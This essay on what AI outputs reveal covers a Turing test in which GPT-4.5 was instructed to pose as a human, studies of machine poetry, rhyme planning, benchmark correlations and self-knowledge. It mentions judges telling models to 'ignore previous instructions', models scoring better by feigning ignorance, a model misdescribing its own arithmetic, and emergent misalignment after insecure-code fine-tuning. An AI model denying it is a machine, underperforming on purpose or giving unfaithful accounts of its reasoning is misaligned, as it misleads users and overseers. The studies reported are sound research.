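Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it recent news and details of the experiment. They also told some models to write as a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, used some slang, left out full stops and usually replied in fewer than five words. This persona knew little about the world and did not pretend otherwise. They chose the persona prompt because it had done best of the five they tried in an earlier study.

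The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
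| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, beat the real people significantly more often than chance in both groups when it was given the persona. Llama with the persona did so only among the Prolific participants. Judges' age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots did not consistently predict how well they did.

In the lower rows, judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain game theory while ELIZA rearranges the user's own sentences. Without the persona, even GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Adding the persona doubled the same model's success rate. The score cannot be a good measure of general intelligence, because it was about the same for systems of very different ability and doubled with a change of manner.

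Jones and Bergen answer that style alone could not have won these games, because the model had to seem more human than the real person it competed against. This is a fair point, since a pass requires competent casual conversation as well as the right manner. But the two competed only on the subjects that the judge raised.

### What the judges asked about

In 61% of games, judges made small talk, asking what the other party had been doing that day or what their job was. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the other party was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and this figure includes questions about current events. (A game could fall into several categories.)

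The reason judges gave most often for their decisions was linguistic style (27% of cases), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Some picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Judges were unusually accurate when they picked a party as human because it did not know something an AI should know. A model can therefore do better at this test by appearing to know less than it does. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence.

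A pass in their experiment is good evidence that a model can hold a short, casual, typed conversation in a consistent character. It is little evidence of whether the model can follow a long argument or weigh the considerations in a moral problem, because few judges tested either ability. It also cannot show that a model describes itself accurately, because the model had to invent a life and deny being a machine to win. The experiment did not include Descartes's test of varied action, since the model only had to send messages.

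The games were also far from the random sampling that Shieber's proof requires, and they were probably too short for his physical limit to apply. If a judge typed 40 words to the machine, there would be about 2^200, or 10^60, plausible versions of the judge's side of the conversation. A complete table of them would still be far too large for any real computer to store. A system that handled small talk well and little else is much more realistic, and a judge who only made small talk could not detect it.

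Later tests have varied the language and the medium. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided three. The model met the pass criterion the researchers had set in advance, but with so few games, judges who could identify the machine 60% of the time might easily have produced the same result.

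Speech seems to be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people reading written group discussions identified the human ones 61% of the time. These readers could not ask questions, so they could judge how the discussions looked but not how the models would have handled a difficult question.

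Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts. Judges in their experiment did best when they said something strange or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions. These methods help a judge identify a machine, but a machine that is easy to identify may still be able to reason. To learn what a model understands, a judge would do better to pick a subject and keep asking about it, as Turing's imagined interrogator does when he questions a witness about the wording of a sonnet.

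## What does a good poem show about the system that wrote it?

Turing's imagined interrogator asks about a sonnet because Turing was answering a critic, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture that Turing (1950) quotes, Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of its own thoughts and feelings, rather than by "the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had done so. This standard depends on what caused the poem as well as how good it is, and a reader cannot see the cause on the page.

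Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, an examiner who wants to know whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion" asks the student questions aloud. Turing imagined such an examination for a machine whose sonnet began "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

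These answers require a sense of metre, knowledge of what people associate with the seasons, and a grasp of how general phrases work. The examiner chooses the questions after reading the poem. A machine that played a recording of a sonnet could not answer them, so a system without understanding is much less likely to pass the examination than to produce the poem. People have written so much about this sonnet that a language model could have learnt a defence of "summer's day" from the commentary. An examiner would do better to ask about a line the model has just written and suggest replacements that nobody has discussed.

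Even a perfect defence would not meet Jefferson's demand, because the reasons an author gives may not be what produced the words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as taught in schools, but it had used a different method. They point out that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. A model might similarly give a good defence of a word it chose for some other reason. The oral examination is therefore better evidence of a system's ability to judge words than of why it wrote them.

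### Can readers tell the difference?

Experiments on machine poetry usually study the readers rather than the system that wrote the poems. In a well-known pair of experiments, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) used poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. Davis (2024) explains in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and used the first five it produced, whatever their quality.

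In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and tried to tell them apart. They were right about 46% of the time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*. With more than 16,000 judgements, a result this far below 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. The readers seem to have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They often complained that a human poem didn't make sense, and the poem they most often took for AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript".

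In the second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that a person had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?* reports that people who thought they were reading AI poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, whether or not AI had written them. The third group preferred the AI poems.

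Porter and Machery think readers preferred these poems partly because they were easier to understand. The imitation of Sylvia Plath, for example, is plainly about sadness. Readers also expected to like human poems better, so when they enjoyed a poem they concluded that a person had written it. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, but the more experienced ones were not measurably better at telling human poems from AI ones.

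Davis accepts this explanation but disputes the paper's title, which calls the two kinds of poem indistinguishable. He proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly sorts about 88% of the poems of each kind. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, which may inflate that figure, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. Readers could have learnt to tell these poems apart in a minute. Davis also found that, except for the Shakespeare sonnets, the imitations had little of the original poets' style. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.

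People with more training in literature have also done poorly at telling AI poems from human ones. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, describe seven months of coaching GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write Hebrew poetry. They asked 50 humanities students and graduates to judge three of its poems and three by established poets. The participants attributed 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to a person. The sample was small, so the true gap could be as large as 18 percentage points, and some of these readers may have had a modest ability to tell the difference.

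In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry correctly identified about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The paper also gives an error rate of 83% for human poems, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) tested four people on 600 poems each. All four had more than ten years' schooling in classical Chinese poetry, but none was a professional poet. They averaged 39% on a measure where a perfect reader would score 100%.

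These experiments show that machine poems can resemble human ones closely enough to mislead a reader. They provide little evidence about whether the system understood its subject, because no one asked it any questions.

### What a single poem hides

Someone who reads one machine poem cannot know whether its best phrase is unusual for that model. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) covers over 1.1 million poems from 16 models, in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One OpenAI model used "quiet" in 66%, and Mistral's models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Two models from different families began haikus about prison with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

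The models could use a wider range of rhymes than they usually did. Each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the top 1% made up about 12%. The comparison is rough because the human collection was far smaller and consisted of published work. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may repeat rhymes less.

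A reader who admires the phrase "in twilight's hush" may credit the model with an eye for evening light, when the model would have opened a poem about taxation with the same phrase. To judge whether a phrase depends on the poem's subject, the reader needs to see what the model writes about other subjects.

### Writing rhymes without hearing them

A poem directly shows some command of form, but this ability may be narrower than it looks. Before a language model processes text, a program usually divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. The model receives these numbers rather than sounds or letters. The number for "blue" doesn't indicate that it rhymes with "through", so the model has to learn this from how people use the words in text.

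*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) examines how much models learn about sound in this way. One test is to tell whether two words rhyme, and it leaves out pairs that share their last three letters so that a model can't rely on spelling. Other tests use a model's internal activity to predict how a word sounds and how many syllables it has. Limited knowledge of sound may help explain why GPT-4o offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" in the example from Mancoridis and colleagues.

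Strict forms in other languages have been harder for models than English quatrains. *Chandomitra* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a Sanskrit verse form with 32 syllables in a set pattern of light and heavy ones. Only 21.6% of its verses had the right number of syllables, and even these consistently broke the pattern. GPT-4 wrote coherent free verse in Hebrew, but Tohar and colleagues could not teach it to follow classical rhyme and metre. Both models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated these tests on newer ones. Still, someone who had seen only GPT-4o's English sonnets would have been wrong to conclude that it had mastered poetic form in general.

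A program can also produce good form with few other abilities. *Deep-speare* (2018) describes a small program built to write quatrains in the manner of Shakespeare's sonnets. One of the researchers, a professor of English literature, rated its quatrains alongside human ones without knowing which were which. The program scored higher than human poets on rhyme and metre, but lower on emotion and readability. Human poets often break the rules deliberately. Porter told New Scientist that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks her expected rhyme scheme on purpose, while ChatGPT's imitations of her never did.

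### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that predicts one word at a time can still plan. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Anthropic, where they worked, says they had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. Tohar and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that GPT-4 failed at strict verse because it predicts one word at a time, whereas rhyme requires planning.

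Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To examine how it did this, they used a second, more readable model trained to reproduce the first one's computations. The second model works with *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits. At the line break, before the first model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

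An active feature might have no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers tested this by changing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different middle to the line, leading up to "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", trying this at each position in the text. It changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

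One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model originally continued, "Illuminating the peaceful night". After the researchers added "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new word spoiled the rhyme, but the line still made sense and led up to it. The model had therefore used the word chosen at the line break to decide the earlier words in the second line.

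The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan. Later work suggests that the ability to plan varies between models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that come before the planned word, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. Hanna and Ameisen found both in simple sentences, especially in a model with 14 billion parameters. But when models from the same family wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance without shaping the line to suit it.

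*What's the plan?* (2026) found that intervening at the line break could change the rhyme in Google's Gemma 2 9B, but not in Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple programs to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity. The useful information was concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, though only larger models had it at the line break. Predicting the rhyme this way doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a program might also predict the next number from the internal activity of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though writing those numbers needs no plan.

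In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same effect in four much smaller models. He replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin does not think this refutes the original finding, since small models may not plan in this way.

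The experiments on Claude are good evidence that at least one model sometimes chooses the last word of a line in advance and writes the line to lead to it. To that extent, its rhymes are not what Jefferson called "the chance fall of symbols". But the model needed little more than the word's sound and its connection with carrots to choose "rabbit". The experiments do not show whether the model understood hunger, or planned anything longer than a line. Researchers studying a sonnet about regret would need to find out whether the model represents regret internally, and whether the same representation guides it when it interprets a story or gives advice.

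### Can language and thought come apart?

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues argue that skill with language is a poor guide to the ability to think. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which includes knowing to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to achieve things in the world. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

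Their evidence comes from people. Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when someone reads, hears or produces sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about what someone else believes. Some people with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose almost all ability to produce or understand language but may still be able to play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

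This division may not apply to language models. People with aphasia can think without much language, but a model that wrote fine poems without understanding them would be the reverse case. The scans show that language and reasoning use different parts of the brain, but not that someone could write a good sonnet using the language areas alone. It is also unclear whether training would produce a similar separation in a language model, which learns both grammar and facts by predicting text. Mahowald and colleagues hypothesize that a model would need separate mechanisms to use language as people do, but they accept that a model can acquire abilities beyond language from text because people put so much of their knowledge into words.

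They judged models' functional competence to be patchy, but that judgement covers models only up to early 2024, and the distinction doesn't depend on it. A poem needs both kinds of competence. In Turing's examination, knowing that "a spring day" won't scan is mostly a matter of form, while knowing why nobody wants to resemble a winter's day requires knowledge of winter and of people. The evidence from aphasia is a reason to test these abilities separately, but it doesn't show how much they differ in a particular model.

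### The reader, the prompt and the best of many poems

A good poem is strong evidence that its author can write in that form and language, provided the author didn't copy it. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the author might have written a fluent line without planning its rhyme. It is weaker still as evidence of understanding, feeling or self-knowledge, because much of what seems to show them may have come from other people.

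Judgments of a poem also depend on readers' expectations and taste. Readers rated the same poems differently depending on who they thought had written them, and many mistook difficult poems for nonsense. Readers misjudged poems long before computers wrote them. Davis recalls an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, published in 1929, in which students praised what George Orwell called "spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes and were unenthusiastic about a sonnet by John Donne.

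The person who writes the prompt can supply a poem's subject, its style and even its apparent self. During the Hebrew workshop, the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose a pen name and create an image of itself. It later wrote a poem that begins, "The first time I said 'I', / It sounded like someone else". Tohar and colleagues see self-reference in the poem and think this narrows the difference between people and machines. But a model that has been kept for months in the role of a poet with an invented identity might well write about identity, whether or not it can examine itself.

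Someone may also have chosen the best of many attempts. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a haiku study in which readers rated AI poems with some human intervention the most beautiful. Tohar and colleagues chose 18 of 30 poems for their reader test to avoid near-duplicates and cover more subjects. A publisher's editor later removed a few poems from the published collection.

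Selection can greatly reduce what a poem is worth as evidence. In the earlier invented example, the probabilities of a good sonnet with and without an understanding of regret were 0.30 and 0.01, a ratio of 30. If each writer makes n independent attempts and a friend shows us the best, the ratio becomes

(1 − 0.70ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The ratio falls to about 5.5 with 20 attempts and about 1.2 with 200. With 200 attempts, a reader who was 50% confident beforehand should end up only about 54% confident, instead of 97%. The sonnet is equally good in each case, so the reader also has to know how many others the friend threw away.

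## Do the abilities of language models rise and fall together?

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. This is why a teacher who reads one good essay can reasonably expect the student to do fairly well in other subjects. If language models follow the same pattern, a model's poem or exam score could be evidence about abilities that nobody has tested. Researchers have found the pattern in the scores of hundreds of models, but they disagree about what causes it.

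### The pattern in people

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line, and about 0 when they are unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported positive correlations between people's scores on very different mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

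Someone with ten test scores for each person can combine them into a single number by giving each test a weight and adding up the results. The *first principal component* is the combination that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are K tests, all on the same scale, and every pair has the same correlation r (zero or more), the share of the variation it captures is

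share = r + (1 − r) ÷ K

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 55% of the variation. With unrelated tests, it accounts for 10% if there are ten tests and 25% if there are four, so percentages from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. In human data, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

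Spearman thought that a single general intelligence caused the pattern. Others have proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use, or that abilities help one another develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical regularity, which psychologists have confirmed many times, from the claim that one ability causes it. Even in people, we can use one score to predict another without knowing why the prediction works.

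### The same pattern in models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these models were slight variations of others, so the researchers removed those that seemed too similar and analysed the remaining 591. The scores came from 12 tests of mathematics, factual knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The researchers then used factor analysis, which is related to the component method. Psychologists also use factor analysis to check what a test measures, as Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in the models' scores.

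Later analyses have also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

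In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component was smaller, accounting for about half the variation. That analysis covered more varied tasks, including questions about videos and a factory-building computer game. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

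Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model with a single number. Their formula is

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable should score about 73%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They calculated this from the same scores they had used to fit the formula, so it shows how well one number summarises known results, and the formula might do worse on a new benchmark.

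### Why the correlations are so high

Models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's, partly because of the tests used, so the stronger correlations do not mean that models have a more unified intelligence. Ilić and Gignac note that their battery had no spatial tasks and that its tests were more alike than those in a full human battery. But human verbal tests are also alike, and they correlate only at about 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac also note that models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so chance affects their scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

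How strongly abilities correlate also depends on which models are compared. Among children aged three to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date has a similar effect on models. Epoch AI notes that models released many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

To estimate how much of the pattern this explains, Krakauer took 19 models with scores on the same five tests and removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. However, models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in how much their developers spent on training. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54. A larger model may do better on two tests even if the tests require different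 abilities.

### One factor or several?

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks mostly correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. They called these factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (here, predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

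Language modelling correlated only weakly with reasoning (0.22), and with so few models the true correlation could have been zero. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, two models from 2022, were the best at predicting text but mediocre at reasoning. A reader impressed by the sonnet's fluency may be responding mostly to an ability like language modelling. But Burnell and colleagues did not test poetry, and they suggest that creative writing might involve abilities their tasks missed. Their statistical model also fitted the data poorly, as expected with almost as many tasks as models, although a second method produced much the same three factors.

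The number of factors depends on which tests and models a researcher includes. Ilić and Gignac included no language-modelling tests, so they could not have found a separate factor for language modelling. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but found only one additional factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024. The later figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for a test of statistical significance. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third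 of the variation even if the scores were random.

Krakauer has somewhat better evidence for a smaller fall. On five tests, the share dropped from 92% among seven models in the earlier period to 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes this to developers adopting different designs and training some models specifically for reasoning or code. The rise in average scores from 59% to 80% may also have contributed. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance has more influence on their order, which lowers the correlations. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found suggests that a strong common factor remains.

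### Why correlated abilities can still be uneven

Suppose three models take tests of two tasks, with these invented results:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 99% | 20% |

The correlation between the tasks is about 0.97, and the first component accounts for about 98% of the variation. Yet even the best of the three models fails task B four times out of five. A correlation depends only on how far each score is from the average for that task, so it would be the same if every model had scored 70 points more on task B.

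When models' scores on two tasks are highly correlated, a model that beats its rivals at one will probably beat them at the other. But someone who has just read a good sonnet by a model usually wants to know whether that model can also give good advice. To predict that from the correlation, they would also need to know how well models typically give advice. We have this kind of background knowledge about people because we have met many who write well and seen what else they can do.

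Real scores can be nearly as lopsided as the invented ones. The 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied averaged 74% on a test of choosing which of two words completes a sentence, where guessing would give 50%, but only 18% on school math word problems. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69. A user in 2024 who relied on that correlation alone would have badly overestimated the models' arithmetic. Most of these models were small, and leading models now solve such problems easily.

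Models and people may also find different things difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. People average about 81% on a picture version, but nine people in a pilot study averaged about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, did better with symbols than with pictures. Their scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that the common factor may not extend to every kind of reasoning.

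A factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. The same is true when every model gets full marks, which is why researchers drop tests that have become too easy.

### What the tests leave out

Researchers rarely include self-modelling or moral reasoning in these batteries. They mostly use tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reading and everyday reasoning, because developers publish scores on these tests and the answers are easy to mark. Ilić and Gignac include a score labelled "Ethics", but it combines exam questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy, and it correlated at 0.98 with a score for medical and health knowledge. It seems to measure academic knowledge, so a model could do well on it without being able to weigh the considerations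 in an unfamiliar moral problem.

The common factor therefore does little to support the broader conclusions people draw from a sonnet about regret. It gives some reason to expect that a model with high scores elsewhere would also do better than its rivals on a written test of moral reasoning, but it does not indicate how good the best model would be. It gives even less reason to expect that a high-scoring model would be good at self-modelling, because a model could know a great deal about chemistry and history and very little about its own behaviour.

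### One ability, or many trained at once?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. They improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

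Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, but they would support different predictions about a task that nobody has trained for or tested. A model with high scores should do well at this task in the deep world, but in the contingent world its scores would reliably predict its performance only on the kinds of task its developers had worked on.

Abilities have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learnt to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

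Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis. Models that score high on this component are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. This seems to reflect Anthropic's decision to focus on coding and similar work, which did not make its models equally good at mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. But Epoch AI's second component was only borderline statistically significant, and a small amount of specialisation is compatible with a large shared ability.

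Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This would make sense in the contingent world, but Epoch AI points out that training for one industry might also improve a model's work in others.

To decide between the two explanations, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training material. If the scores still followed the common factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily tell what is unusual for it. Researchers also pay more attention to benchmarks that the best models fail, so the well-known tests may give a misleading picture. Moral questions would be a poor choice because developers deliberately train models to answer them acceptably.

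The two worlds are extremes, and the truth may lie between them. Training in mathematics might help with physics and coding but do nothing for poetry. A high score would then justify predictions about related tasks, and researchers would have to find out by experiment which tasks were related.

### Training a model on one narrow task

A more direct experiment is to train a model on one narrow task and measure how its performance on unrelated tasks changes. Successful training should improve that performance if a single ability underlies all the tasks, but leave it unchanged or even lower it if the abilities are separate.

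Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). This is weak evidence that training can improve one ability at the expense of another. The models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the extra training may not have caused the whole difference.

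*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained them further on answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling replies to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for coding. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because narrow training led to broad, unwanted behaviour.

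The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material, and neither produced the effect. The context of the flawed code therefore seems to have mattered, since neither practice at coding nor writing flawed code was enough to cause the broad change. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model writes as a kind of character, which may explain this result. Someone who gives insecure code to a person who hasn't asked for it is probably careless or malicious, and such a character would behave badly in other conversations too. Showing students what a security flaw looks like doesn't imply either trait, so on this account the educational examples wouldn't lead to bad behavior elsewhere.

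Similar narrow outputs can therefore justify different predictions. Insecure code was a sign of wider problems in a model trained on unexplained flaws but not in one trained on the educational version, so a reader who saw only the code would not know which prediction to make.

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but these effects are on what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that starts to insult people probably already knew how, since its original training text contained plenty of insults. Emergent misalignment is therefore not evidence that a model that gets better at one task will get better at others. Researchers could test this by teaching a model something it could not do before, such as playing a newly invented board game, and checking whether it also improved at tasks with no obvious connection to the game.

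## Does a model know its own behaviour better than an observer does?

Benchmark scores reveal little about how well a model knows itself, and asking the model can produce inaccurate answers. A chatbot will readily describe its strengths, its reasons for an answer or what it would do in an emergency. But its training text includes news articles, research papers and fiction about AI systems, as well as people's accounts of themselves. It can learn from these how an AI system is expected to describe itself, and repeat that description whether or not it is accurate.

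*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are generic. Given only an abstract description of a behaviour, models predicted how often they would show it, but their predictions had almost no correlation (0.04) with what they then did.

Self-modelling covers several kinds of knowledge, and a model might have one without the others:

- Facts about itself, such as which company developed it.
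- Its likely behaviour, such as how it would answer a given question.
- The limits of its knowledge, such as which tasks it will fail.
- The causes of its answers, such as which features of a flat led it to recommend that one.

### Facts about itself

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of tasks that test a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A correct answer may simply repeat information the model was given. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o correctly stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI. The model probably got this from its training data or from instructions at the start of the conversation.

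Laine and colleagues also had models predict their own replies to hypothetical prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models of that time, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did moderately well. Binder and colleagues later trained models to predict their own behaviour and tested them on the dataset. The models improved on one task that resembled their training, but not consistently on the others.

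### Reading one's own thermometer

Suppose a model correctly reports that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its developers corrected its multiplication thousands of times during training, anyone who read those corrections could conclude the same. The report is more interesting if the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own states that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

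Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model should count as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use at the same or lower computational cost. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now report correctly whether they have a fever, but anyone else in the room could do so by reading the same thermometer.

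Their experiment involves another kind of temperature, the *sampling temperature*, which controls how randomly a program picks each token from a language model's probabilities. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. In an earlier study, Comşa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had helped to cause the report.

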